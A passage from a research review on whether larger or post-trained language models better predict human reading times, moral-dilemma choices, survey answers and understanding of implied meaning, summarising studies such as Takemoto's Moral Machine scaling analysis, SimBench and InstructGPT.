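### Larger models and reading times

An older line of research on reading times found that scale can make a model less like people. People tend to read unexpected words more slowly, and psychologists measure unexpectedness by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in context. They first predict reading times from simple features such as word length, then add the model's surprisals and measure how much the prediction improves.

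Oh and Linzen (2026) recount that in early studies, models that predicted text better also helped more in predicting reading times. The pattern reversed with larger models. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) compared 17 released models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used the reading times of 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story, and the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. Within every family, larger models were better at predicting the text but less useful for predicting the reading data.

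The models within a family mostly differ in size and share their training data, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of parameter count than the one by Ziems and colleagues. More training data has a similar effect, though. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) tracked models during training and found that most fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, and that further training made the fit worse. The paper attributes the poor results of large released models mainly to their huge amounts of training text. The developers of Qwen3 used 18,000 times as much text as those two billion tokens.

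*Eyettention II* (2026), a system that predicts the path of a reader's eyes, also worked better with smaller language models than with larger ones from the same family.

### Explanations for the poorer fit

Oh and Schuler traced much of the effect to nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", a large model predicts "Presley" with near certainty, but readers still take time over it. Larger models have learned more of these associations, so they underestimate reading times for such words. The statistical fit compensates by giving surprisal more weight, so it overestimates the time people spend on function words such as conjunctions.

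Memorisation of the test passages can exaggerate the tendency of larger models to fit reading times worse, but does not cause it. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) trained three models with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters on text that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with the passages. The larger models still fitted reading times worse on all five datasets. When they deliberately trained the models on the passages, the effect became stronger.

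*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that reading speed depends mostly on very local statistics, such as how often a word follows the one or two before it. Readers usually spend under 250 milliseconds on a word, and well before that time is up, the brain has to prepare the next eye movement. Michaelov and Levy argue that at that point the reader has probably not fully worked out how the previous words fit together, so any expectation about the next word has to rest on something simpler.

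They tested this with three families of models, including Pythia, a set of ten models trained on the same data. For each model at each stage of training, they measured how closely its surprisals matched simple counts of words, word pairs and triples, and how well they matched reading times. The two measures rose and fell together. On one English dataset, the correlation between them was 0.993 for Pythia when the counts were of word pairs and the reading time was the time readers first spend on a word. Models learn these local patterns early and later move away from them as they learn to use more context, which would explain the peak at two billion tokens.

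The results in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limit how far this account applies. The researchers trained five Chinese models, differing only in size, on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on three eye-movement datasets. The table shows how much adding surprisal improved the log-likelihood of predictions of total reading time. The datasets differ in size, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

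| Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models fit reading times better on the novel and worse on the encyclopaedia-style passages, while mid-sized models fit best on the news. Local statistics cannot fully explain the difference. During training, the 1.4B model moved away from three-word statistics by the same amount on the novel and the news, but its fit to total reading time then fell from its peak by 3% on the novel and 24% on the news.

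Zhu and colleagues suggest that the type of text may matter, but they used only one novel. Genre alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because Oh and colleagues found the opposite trend on five English datasets, one of which is also from an Agatha Christie detective novel. The direction of the effect apparently also depends on the language or the particular dataset, so a result from one collection of reading times is weak evidence about scale in general.

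### Human-like predictions inside larger models

These studies all use a model's final output. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, each refining the previous layer's result, and researchers can also compute word probabilities from an intermediate layer by skipping the later ones. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, did this for 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. When they used each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted human data at least as well as smaller ones.

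Early layers best fitted quick responses, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word. Later layers best fitted slower ones, such as the time people take to choose the word that continues a sentence, and the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Early layers also resembled word-pair statistics more closely, which agrees with Michaelov and Levy's proposal. On this view, a large model contains a simpler predictor that resembles a fast reader, and its later layers improve on that predictor.

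Picking the best layer after seeing the human data favours large models, because they have more layers to choose from. Kuribayashi and colleagues answer that their result does not depend on a few lucky layers. In many of the larger models, around 80% of the internal layers beat the best final-layer result in the same family, though the share was much lower for some Pythia models. But on one dataset of word choices, larger models did worse even at their best layer, and in several languages other than English the negative trend remained.

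Surprisals from a larger model's ordinary output are still often a poorer guide to reading times than a smaller model's. But the larger model has not lost the information that fits human reading. Laubrock similarly found information inside models that their answers did not reflect.

### Which human behaviour improves with scale

The survey and reading studies test models on different tasks, which helps reconcile their results. In the work of Ziems and colleagues, the model predicts what people did. In the reading studies, it predicts the next word of the text, and researchers use its surprisal as a stand-in for the reader's. A model that gets better at predicting the author's words can therefore become a worse substitute for a reader, who knows less and has little time. The reading studies do not show that a larger model would be worse at predicting reading times if it were given that task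 directly.

In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared Pythia models' predictions with people's answers to 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". At least 100 people had supplied the next word for each sentence. The models ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally ranked people's answers more accurately. Earlier work had found that larger models in the same family predicted reading times less accurately, so differences in training cannot explain the contrast.

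The larger models also relied less on local word statistics. The correlation between their predictions and counts of five-word sequences fell from 0.57 in the 70M model to 0.44 in the 2.8B model. Relying less on these statistics seems to make models worse at predicting how fast people read but better at predicting what they write when completing a sentence. People completing a sentence have time to consider its meaning and use what they know about the subject.

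Even so, the best model was far from accurate. When about three in four people gave the same word, it typically assigned that word a probability of only about 0.25. A model can therefore get better at ranking people's answers and still estimate poorly how many people will give each one. The gains from longer training also shrank, and performance declined slightly at the end.

The evidence is mixed on whether scale improves predictions of slow, considered behaviour and harms predictions of fast, automatic behaviour. The N400 evidence partly supports this division, since Kuribayashi and colleagues note that earlier studies found larger models better at predicting brain responses. Timkey et al. (2026) complicate it. Using eye movements from hundreds of participants, they found that next-word probabilities explain the early stages of reading but not the difficulty of fitting a word into its context,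 which shows up when people look back and reread. Larger models also did not predict choices between gambles better after fine-tuning, although such choices are slow and considered.

Whether a behaviour depends on what people know or on what limits them may be a better dividing line than speed. Scale helps most when behaviour follows from knowledge that appears in text, such as common opinions or which word makes sense in a sentence. It helps less, or not at all, when behaviour depends on limits and habits that text rarely records, such as a short memory, an unusual attitude to risk or slow recognition of a familiar name. Most judgements about hints and morals seem closer to the first group. Even for those, these experiments are evidence for adding scale only to base models, and they don't separate the effect of more parameters from that of more text.

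## Surveys of many released models of different sizes

The controlled series of Ziems and colleagues stops at 12 billion parameters and contains only base models. Released models go up to about a trillion parameters, and most are the assistants that people use. Surveys of these models show how judgement varies over a much wider range of sizes, but the results are harder to interpret because the models also differ in their training.

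### Moral dilemmas and the distance from human preferences

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people from 233 countries made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot save everyone. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations, with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on dilemmas of this kind. A configuration is one version of a model in one mode, so a model that can either answer directly or reason first can count twice.

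The dilemmas vary nine factors. Six describe the characters: their age, sex, social status, fitness, species (human or pet) and whether they are crossing the road legally. The others are how many characters are on each side, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve. Most configurations judged 10,000 dilemmas, but those that reason before answering judged 5,000 because they take longer.

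For each factor, Takemoto calculates an effect, which is the average change in the probability of sparing someone when only that factor changes. If a model spares the larger group in 75% of dilemmas and the smaller group in 25%, the effect of number is 0.50. Nine such effects describe a model's preferences and nine more describe people's. The distance between them is

D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

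where m₁ to m₉ are the model's effects and h₁ to h₉ are the human ones.

If there were only two factors, people's effects might be 0.5 for sparing more characters and 0.2 for sparing fitter ones. A model with effects of 0.9 and 0.5 would then have a distance of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, and so would a model with effects of 0.1 and −0.1. The first model has the same preferences as people, but stronger. The second is barely affected by the number of characters and slightly favours less fit ones. A model that always chooses what most people choose can therefore be far from people by this measure, which matters because post-training tends to make answers more uniform.

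### A slow improvement with size

Larger models were closer to people. The power law that fits best is

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where S is the number of parameters. Ten times the parameters multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10), or 0.79, which is a reduction of about 21%. Halving the distance takes 2^(1/0.10), or 1,024, times the parameters. This figure is very sensitive to the exponent. The exponent's standard error is 0.01, and a change of that size in either direction gives anything from about 550 to 2,200 times.

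The largest model in the sample has 3,700 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the distance halves little more than once across the whole range. In a version of the fit that allows for differences between model families, the distance is 1.39 at 1 billion parameters, 0.89 at 100 billion and 0.71 at 1,000 billion. Halving it again from 0.71 would take a model with roughly a quadrillion parameters.

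The improvement may not follow a power law exactly. Takemoto reports an R² of 0.50 for the power law and 0.47 for a formula in which the distance falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in model size.

An R² of 0.50 means that size statistically accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance. After allowing for family, models typically lie 0.095 above or below the line on a log₁₀ scale, which is about as much as the line falls with ten times the parameters (0.096). A model that is one standard deviation closer to people than its size predicts is therefore about as close as a typical model with ten times the parameters.

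This unexplained half includes the effects of pretraining data, post-training and whether a model reasons before answering. Some of the scatter probably comes from wrong estimates of size, and some from models that react to the wording of the prompt or avoid choosing. Random sampling error should be a small part, since each configuration judged thousands of dilemmas. The explained half also reflects more than size. As Takemoto acknowledges, larger models tend to have bigger computing budgets and more advanced training methods, and a regression on size includes the effects of these in its estimate of the effect of size.

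By eye, the large models also scatter less around the line than the small ones. Takemoto suggests that they may be converging on a common moral profile or just be more consistent. Another possibility is that the few companies able to build very large models train them in similar ways.

### Release date as a stand-in for training quality

Takemoto tried to separate size from progress in training by adding each model's release date to a regression that also gives each model family its own starting level and slope for size. Better data, architectures and post-training accumulate over time, so if they matter, a new model should be closer to human judgements than an old one of the same size. Adding the date did not improve the fit (p = 0.76), and the variation in distance that size did not explain showed no trend over time.

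This is weak evidence against an effect of training quality, partly because 95% of the models date from 2024 and 2025. The estimated effect of one year is about a 2% increase in distance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from an 8% decrease to a 14% increase. The data therefore can't rule out that a year of progress in training reduces distance by 8%, which is as much as the fit predicts from slightly more than doubling the parameters.

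Release date is also a crude measure of training, because two developers can release models on the same day after training them very differently. If one developer consistently trains its models better than another, the regression counts the advantage as a family effect. One of its five "families" combines all models other than DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, including GPT and Claude.

In the same analysis, however, models that reason before answering were significantly closer to people, and developers usually produce such models through extra post-training. Because the regression includes reasoning as a separate factor, its estimate of the effect of release date excludes one of the main advances in training during those two years.

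Two other choices limit the conclusion further. Takemoto took the sizes of closed models from estimates published in a paper about detecting errors in medical notes. Random errors in these estimates would make the effect of size look smaller, and systematic errors could distort it in either direction. Takemoto also favoured tuned models over base models, because base models often give unusable answers to conversational prompts. This was sensible for the test, but nearly all the models have therefore had post-training, so the survey cannot show what post-training does.

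*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives accuracy figures for some newer open models on Moral Machine dilemmas. With a hint about each case, the 9B version of Qwen3.5 predicted 61% correctly and the 397B version 70%. However, Mistral Small also reached 70% with 24 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as the larger Qwen model. Without the hint, Llama 3.3 70B did best, at 71%, six points ahead of the newer Llama 4 Maverick. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but in this group the differences between developers are about as large as the effect of size.

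### SimBench

The Moral Machine, which covers one narrow kind of judgement, is one of the 20 datasets that Hu and colleagues combined in SimBench. For some questions, participants say what they would do, such as which gamble they would choose. For others, they describe themselves, judge something such as how funny a joke is, or answer a factual question. On factual questions, the model has to predict how many people will get the answer wrong. The participants come from more than 130 countries.

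One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions about everyone who took part in a given study, with at most 500 from each dataset. The other has 6,343 questions about specific groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, drawn from five large surveys. For each question, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / average TVD(P, U))

Here P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the model's forecast, U is a guess that gives every answer equal probability, and TVD is the total variation distance. The denominator is averaged over all questions in the dataset because the distance for a single question is zero when people split evenly.

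Using this average changes the scores of individual questions. In the train example, the confident forecast is off by 0.25 and the even guess by 0.20, so the confident forecast scored −25 on that question alone. If the even guess is off by 0.335 on average across the dataset, the confident forecast scores 25 and the even guess 40. A model can therefore score above zero on a question where an even guess would have done better, and only its average score over the dataset shows whether it beat even guessing.

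Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. Those whose size is known have 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with 40.8 out of 100. Its forecasts were off by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.35 for an even guess. Most models scored below 20, and ten, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer, did worse than an even guess.

Models did best on ordinary opinion survey questions and worse on choices, including the Moral Machine dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about manipulating others, belief in conspiracies and which jokes are funny. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training discourages models from expressing such views, even when the task is to predict them.

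Predicting particular groups was also harder than predicting whole populations. Scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are and by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. These drops are probably larger than they would be on typical questions, because Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differ most.

### The size trend and its exceptions

Within most model families, scores rose with the number of parameters.

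| Models | SimBench scores by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, tuned | 3B: −12.0; 7B: 6.4; 14B: 20.8; 32B: 23.8; 72B: 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 8B: −0.2; 70B: 16.6; 405B: 28.4 |
| Gemma 3, tuned | 4B: −1.9; 12B: 18.6; 27B: 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.5B: −3.0; 1.5B: 5.3; 3B: 8.8; 7B: 8.8; 14B: 11.9; 32B: 12.3; 72B: 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 8B: 4.1; 70B: 1.2 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of points. The tuned Llama models fit this well, gaining 18 points per tenfold increase from 8B to 70B and 16 from 70B to 405B. The tuned Qwen models gain 14 points from 7B to 14B, a doubling in size, but only 7 more from 14B to 72B, a fivefold increase. Ziems and colleagues read the results as log-linear among smaller models with diminishing returns among larger ones, which describes Qwen better than Llama. The tuned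 models gain more from size than the base models do.

The tuned Gemma models do not improve between 12B and 27B. Among the Llama base models, the 70B version scores three points below the 8B one, but this may be because Hu and colleagues ran the 70B base models with four bits per parameter instead of the eight they used for smaller ones. When they reduced the precision of a tuned 8B Llama model from sixteen bits to four, the error increased by 0.01, which is equivalent to roughly three points. But the same reduction had almost no effect on a 7B Qwen model, and lower precision can't explain why the larger Llama model shows no sign of an advantage.

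Comparing model families gives a rough idea of how much training matters. The tuned Qwen2.5 14B model scores 20.8 and the tuned Llama 3.1 70B model 16.6, although the Llama model is five times as large. At about 70 billion parameters, Qwen is 11 points ahead, and Llama matches it only at 405 billion. On this benchmark, the differences between the two developers' methods affect the score about as much as a five- or sixfold increase in parameters. The scatter in Takemoto's results suggests an effect of roughly similar size for moral dilemmas.

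The trend does not hold on every subject. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared twelve released models on 30 tests of how ordinary users think and behave. The smallest GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models averaged 60.3 for simulation quality, while the larger versions averaged 56.5. The gap is small, but opposite in direction to SimBench's. A possible reason is that more capable models have learned more about good security practice and overestimate how much ordinary people follow it.

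### Reasoning before answering

The two surveys seem to disagree about reasoning. In Takemoto's most detailed regression, the distance from people is 30% smaller for models that reason before answering than for standard models at 1 billion parameters, 20% smaller at 10 billion and 9% smaller at 100 billion. The predicted benefit disappears at about 545 billion. Size matters about half as much among reasoning models as among standard ones.

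Hu and colleagues found no clear benefit from extra reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46, a statistically significant drop, when it could write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The score of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 27.77 to 28.99 when it was set to reason longer, but that rise is small enough to be chance. Asking models to think step by step also made little difference. GPT-4.1 went from 34.55 to 33.11 and DeepSeek-V3 from 32.89 to 33.16.

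Size could account for part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues tried reasoning only on strong models, which are probably large, and Takemoto's fit predicts little benefit for very large models. But small models don't seem to predict people's behaviour much better after reasoning either. *OmniSimulator* (2026) turned on reasoning in several Qwen3 models predicting a user's next actions from their past behaviour. It found little or no consistent gain, and some models got worse. The models mostly wrote generic justifications instead of working out what the user might be thinking.

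*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) compared open models with reasoning on and off as they predicted individual people's survey answers. Turning reasoning on changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, but it brought the spread of answers closer to that of real people. For Gemma 4, the variance rose from 83% to 93% of the human variance. Reasoning also made predictions 3 to 21 times slower.

A more likely explanation is that the tasks are different. In Takemoto's test, a model makes the choice itself, and it has to keep track of who is in the car, who is crossing illegally and who dies if the car swerves. A small model that answers immediately may mix these details up, and writing them out should help. In SimBench, the questions are mostly short and the difficulty is predicting how people answer them, which reasoning adds no new facts about. Hu and colleagues also suggest that reasoning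 makes forecasts too rational, because people often answer using quick rules of thumb.

Hu and colleagues compared each model with itself, whereas Takemoto's regression combines models whose reasoning can be switched on and off with models built for reasoning. Some of the benefit in Takemoto's results may therefore come from extra training rather than from the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

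### Newer models on SimBench's survey questions

The best models in SimBench are now well behind the frontier. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen newer models on 961 questions, most of them from the opinion surveys in SimBench. It expresses accuracy as a number of people, so its scores are not comparable with SimBench scores. A model is "worth" r respondents if its mean squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a sample of 6 is typically off by about 20 percentage points and a sample of 23 by about 10.

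An even guess was worth 4.4 respondents. Five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters were worth 6 to 8, and the strongest closed models, GPT-6-astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were worth 21 and 23. Bang and colleagues conclude that larger and higher-tier models do better. Among the five open models, though, nearly four times the parameters added little more than one respondent. The large gains are among closed models, where those in higher price tiers probably have more parameters but may also be trained differently.

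The three smallest open models also show why a model can do worse than an even guess. When Bang and colleagues read the probabilities of individual answers directly from these models, the models were worth only 1.3 to 3.9 respondents, because they were overconfident and gave too little weight to answers such as "don't know". A correction with two adjustable numbers, fitted on other surveys, raised this to between 6.2 and 7.1 respondents, so the original probabilities did contain information about public opinion but were poorly calibrated. Some of the small models that scored below zero in SimBench may have the same problem, although Hu and colleagues questioned their tuned models differently.

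The closed models' remaining errors are also similar. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points on an answer, the second-best model was off in the same direction 93% of the time, even though the two models come from different developers. Combining all sixteen models gave an estimate about as accurate as a survey of 25 respondents, barely better than the best model alone. Bang and colleagues suggest that the models draw on much the same public record and miss the same information.

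Supplying that information can make up for a weaker model. On a set of recent US polls, GPT-6.1-sol was worth 24 respondents and Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31. When Bang and colleagues put the real results for half of a poll's questions into the prompt, GPT-6.1-sol was worth 41 respondents on the other half. Recent results from other pollsters helped much less, so the benefit came mainly from learning about that particular survey.

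### Memorised results and related models

A model that has seen a survey's published results can do well without understanding the people who answered. Larger models recall more facts, so recall alone could make them score higher. Takemoto argues that the Moral Machine dilemmas are new combinations of factors that models are unlikely to have seen. This makes it unlikely that models memorised individual cases, but the experiment's overall findings have been public since 2018. A model could have learned from articles about the experiment that people prefer to spare the young, then applied this to new dilemmas.

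The evidence on memorisation is more reassuring for opinion surveys. Hu and colleagues note that most of their data sits in specialised files that web scrapers rarely read as text, and that even the best models score only about 60 on the US opinion questions most likely to have leaked. Bang and colleagues did find a suspicious result. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from a famous American survey, but between 13 and 79 on the other six surveys. When they then used 250 questions from polls conducted after all the models were trained, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Memorisation may inflate some scores, but it doesn't explain why the stronger models lead.

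These surveys also provide less independent evidence than they would if their models were unrelated. Takemoto's 75 configurations include successive versions of the same model and different modes of one version, and related models tend to make related errors. The regression allows for this by grouping models into families, but five families are too few to estimate how families differ. The fitted correlation between the families' starting levels and slopes is exactly −1, which usually means that a regression is too complex for its data.

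Surveying more released models would not solve the main problem, because size and training would still vary together. SimBench contains one comparison that avoids this problem. OLMo 2 13B, an open model, scored −20.5 after instruction tuning alone and 9.4 after both instruction and preference tuning. The two versions have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, and Hu and colleagues questioned them in the same way. The 30-point difference is larger than the tuned Llama 3.1 models' gain from a fiftyfold increase in size.

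## Experiments on post-training: understanding what a speaker means

The best-known comparison of a base model with its tuned version comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues tuned GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and had people compare the answers. These models are long obsolete, but few later experiments have compared a small tuned model with such a large untuned one.

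### Raters who preferred the smaller model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. The contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter preference model on these rankings. The difference between the scores it gives two answers predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. For example, a difference of 1 predicts that they will prefer it 73% of the time.

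In the last step, the researchers used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on another 31,000 prompts. They also mixed in some pretraining text, because the model otherwise got worse at standard language tests.

Raters preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data the researchers had not used in training. They even preferred the 1.3B version to the 175B GPT-3. Tuning the 175B model took less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had done more to make the models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

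Part of this advantage comes from treating a prompt as a request. In one example, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story requests, about a child, a young man and another child. This is a reasonable way to continue a web page of writing exercises, but it doesn't provide the story the prompt asked for.

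Ouyang and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few examples to put it into an "instruction-following" mode. The 175B InstructGPT then won 71% of comparisons with GPT-3 instead of 85%, so its odds of winning fell from almost 6 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. The prompt closed much of the gap, which suggests that GPT-3 could often work out what people wanted once the situation was clear. Even with this prompt, the large GPT-3 lost to the small InstructGPT.

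The raters had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what a customer wanted from the text alone, and they could like an answer that missed the point of the question. Other contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the models had not merely learned the tastes of one small team.

The kind of tuning data also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two collections of standard language tasks such as classification and translation, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. All three models are the same size, so the advantage comes from training. Ouyang and colleagues note that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, and that public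 collections may lack the variety of real requests.

### A test with 600 hints

Ruis and colleagues tested understanding more directly. They took 600 exchanges from an existing collection of English dialogues, each with a reply that implies yes or no, like Juan's answer to Esther. The model has to choose between two endings, "which means no" and "which means yes". These differ only in the last word, so the choice depends on how the model interprets the reply. They repeated the test with six wordings of the prompt, and with up to 30 solved examples before the question.

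Five people answered each question, and their average accuracy was 86.2%. The best possible score is not much higher, because some of the official answers are wrong. On 30 of the 600 questions, at most one of the five people agreed with the official answer, and Ruis and colleagues judged 18 of these to be labelling errors. In one, the question is "Are you busy?", the reply is "I'm drowning in work", and the official answer is no.

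The table gives the accuracy of some of the models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Post-training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | None | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| BlenderBot 2.7B | Conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Flan-T5 11B | One instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| text-davinci-001 | Varied individual instructions | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4 | Varied individual instructions | 81.8% | 82.0% |

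Without examples, the best base models scored only around 60%. Tuning on conversations did not help, which is surprising because conversations are full of hints. However, BlenderBot, the model tuned this way, is small and old, so this is weak evidence about dialogue data in general.

Models like Flan-T5 learn from many examples that share one instruction, such as "translate this sentence". The more successful models learned from examples that each have their own instruction. Ruis and colleagues suggest that this variety enables smaller models to understand hints. The comparison of InstructGPT with FLAN and T0 fits this explanation. Size does not explain the difference, because a tuned model from Cohere with 6 billion parameters scored 66.3% without examples, more than Flan-T5 with 11 billion.

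### The same model before and after tuning

Cohere's models provide the cleanest evidence in the study. According to Ruis and colleagues, the company's 52-billion-parameter base model and the version tuned on individual instructions differ only in that tuning. They also tested a base and a tuned version with 6 billion parameters.

| Solved examples in the prompt | 6B base | 6B tuned | 52B base | 52B tuned |
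|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 60.2% |
| One | 57.9% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 72.8% |
| Five | 60.9% | 68.6% | 65.1% | 75.4% |

Tuning improved the 52B model's score by less than 2 points when the prompt contained no examples, but by about 10 points when it contained one or five. Someone who looked only at the results without examples would conclude that tuning hardly helps a large model, and that the small tuned model understands hints better than the large one.

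Ruis and colleagues thought that a single example showed the model what kind of answer to give, since one example is unlikely to teach it to understand hints. A model may, for instance, assign "yes" a higher probability than "no" after almost any text, and so get most of the "no" questions wrong even if it has understood the replies. To test this, they gave the examples random answers. The tuned 52B model still scored 72.0% with one example, so it had not needed correct answers. The base model fell from 63.0% to 58.3%.

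This supports the view that the tuned model could already interpret many of the hints and only needed to be shown the format. It also shows how much a result can depend on how researchers ask the question. When Ruis and colleagues showed text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, both versions of an exchange and asked which was coherent, it reached at most 59% accuracy without examples, compared with 71% in the usual test.

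### Whether tuned models gain more from size

Ruis and colleagues found that tuned models also improve faster as they get larger. With five examples, accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points per billion parameters between Cohere's two tuned models and by 0.04 points per billion between the 6.7B and 175B versions of GPT-3. If these rates held, a tuned Cohere model would reach human accuracy at 125 billion parameters, and GPT-3 at 642 billion.

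These slopes exaggerate the difference because the GPT-3 line covers much larger models, and an extra billion parameters is a much smaller proportional increase for a 175B model than for a 6B one. Per tenfold increase in size, the tuned Cohere models gained 7.3 points, while GPT-3 and Cohere's own base models each gained 4.5. Tuning therefore seems to have raised the benefit of size by a factor of about 1.6 instead of almost four.

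The extrapolations are even less reliable, because each line has only two points, too few to determine how accuracy grows with model size. If accuracy rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in parameters, the tuned Cohere model would need about 1.6 trillion parameters to match people, and GPT-3 would need over a quadrillion.

Even the smaller difference in slope is uncertain. With five examples, going from 6B to 52B added about 4 points for Cohere's base models and about 7 for the tuned ones. That 3-point difference is no larger than the variation in some of these models' scores between prompt wordings.

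OpenAI's first series of tuned models shows the same pattern. With five examples, accuracy rose from 57.6% for the smallest model to 74.5% for the largest, a gain of 17 points, compared with 13 points for the GPT-3 base models.

However, OpenAI had not published the sizes of these tuned models or how it had trained them, and its method differed from InstructGPT's, so nobody outside the company could say whether instruction tuning, preference tuning or something else had made the difference. Ruis and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that ten tuned models from two companies did well, and that training on individual instructions was the most obvious thing they had in common. The argument is plausible, but only the Cohere models can be compared before and after tuning, and Cohere's data is not public either.

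### Following models through each stage of training

This objection led to *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tested 22 models whose training is public. Eighteen are versions of six models, each tested as a base model, after instruction tuning, and again after preference tuning with DPO. The other four are Qwen3 base models.

Their test, ALTPRAG, contains short exchanges with two possible replies that say much the same thing in different ways. In one, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The other can reply "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is candid and the second is a joke. The model has to explain in a paragraph what the speaker intends by one reply and when someone might prefer it to the other.

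OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each. Three of the researchers checked all 1,298 items and kept the 650 they all approved. Each item has one question about each of its two replies, for a total of 1,300 questions. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, compared two models' explanations and chose the one closer to the reference. The table shows how often it chose the explanation from the later training stage.

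| Model | Instruction tuning against base | Preference tuning against instruction tuning | Preference tuning against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% | About 90% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% | 85.8% |
| OLMoE (7B, 1B active) | 67.6% | 55.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% | 89.0% |

Every fully tuned model beat its own base model at least 80% of the time. Both stages usually helped, and preference tuning helped every model. Ruis and colleagues could not have found this, because they did not know which stages OpenAI's models had gone through.

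The exception is OLMo-2 32B, where the base model beat the instruction-tuned version by 56.7% to 43.2%. This contradicts Yu and colleagues' claim that the order of the stages is the same across model families and sizes. They also report a significant improvement at every stage on a separate ten-point scale, so their two measures seem to give conflicting results for this model.

The exception may be part of a trend, since instruction tuning also won less often for the 70B Llama model than for the 8B one. A strong base model with a good prompt may already write explanations as good as those it would be trained to imitate. Preference tuning does not have this limit, because it requires only a judgement of which of two answers is better. This explanation is speculative, and two model families are not enough to establish the trend.

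Yu and colleagues also compared base models of different sizes. The 70B Llama base model beat the smaller one by 66% to 34%. Both learned from the same pretraining text, so this is good evidence that size helps on its own.

The amount of text probably matters as well. Qwen3 1.7B averaged 6.48 on the ten-point scale and OLMo-2 7B averaged 6.13, although OLMo-2 has about four times as many parameters. OLMo-2 was trained on 4 trillion tokens, a ninth as many as Qwen3. Yu and colleagues credit the volume of text, but the two collections also differ in content, so this comparison can't separate quantity from quality. Either way, pretraining accounts for much more of the ability than the earlier study suggested, since newer base models also do well on the test that Ruis and colleagues used.

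### References and verdicts from OpenAI models

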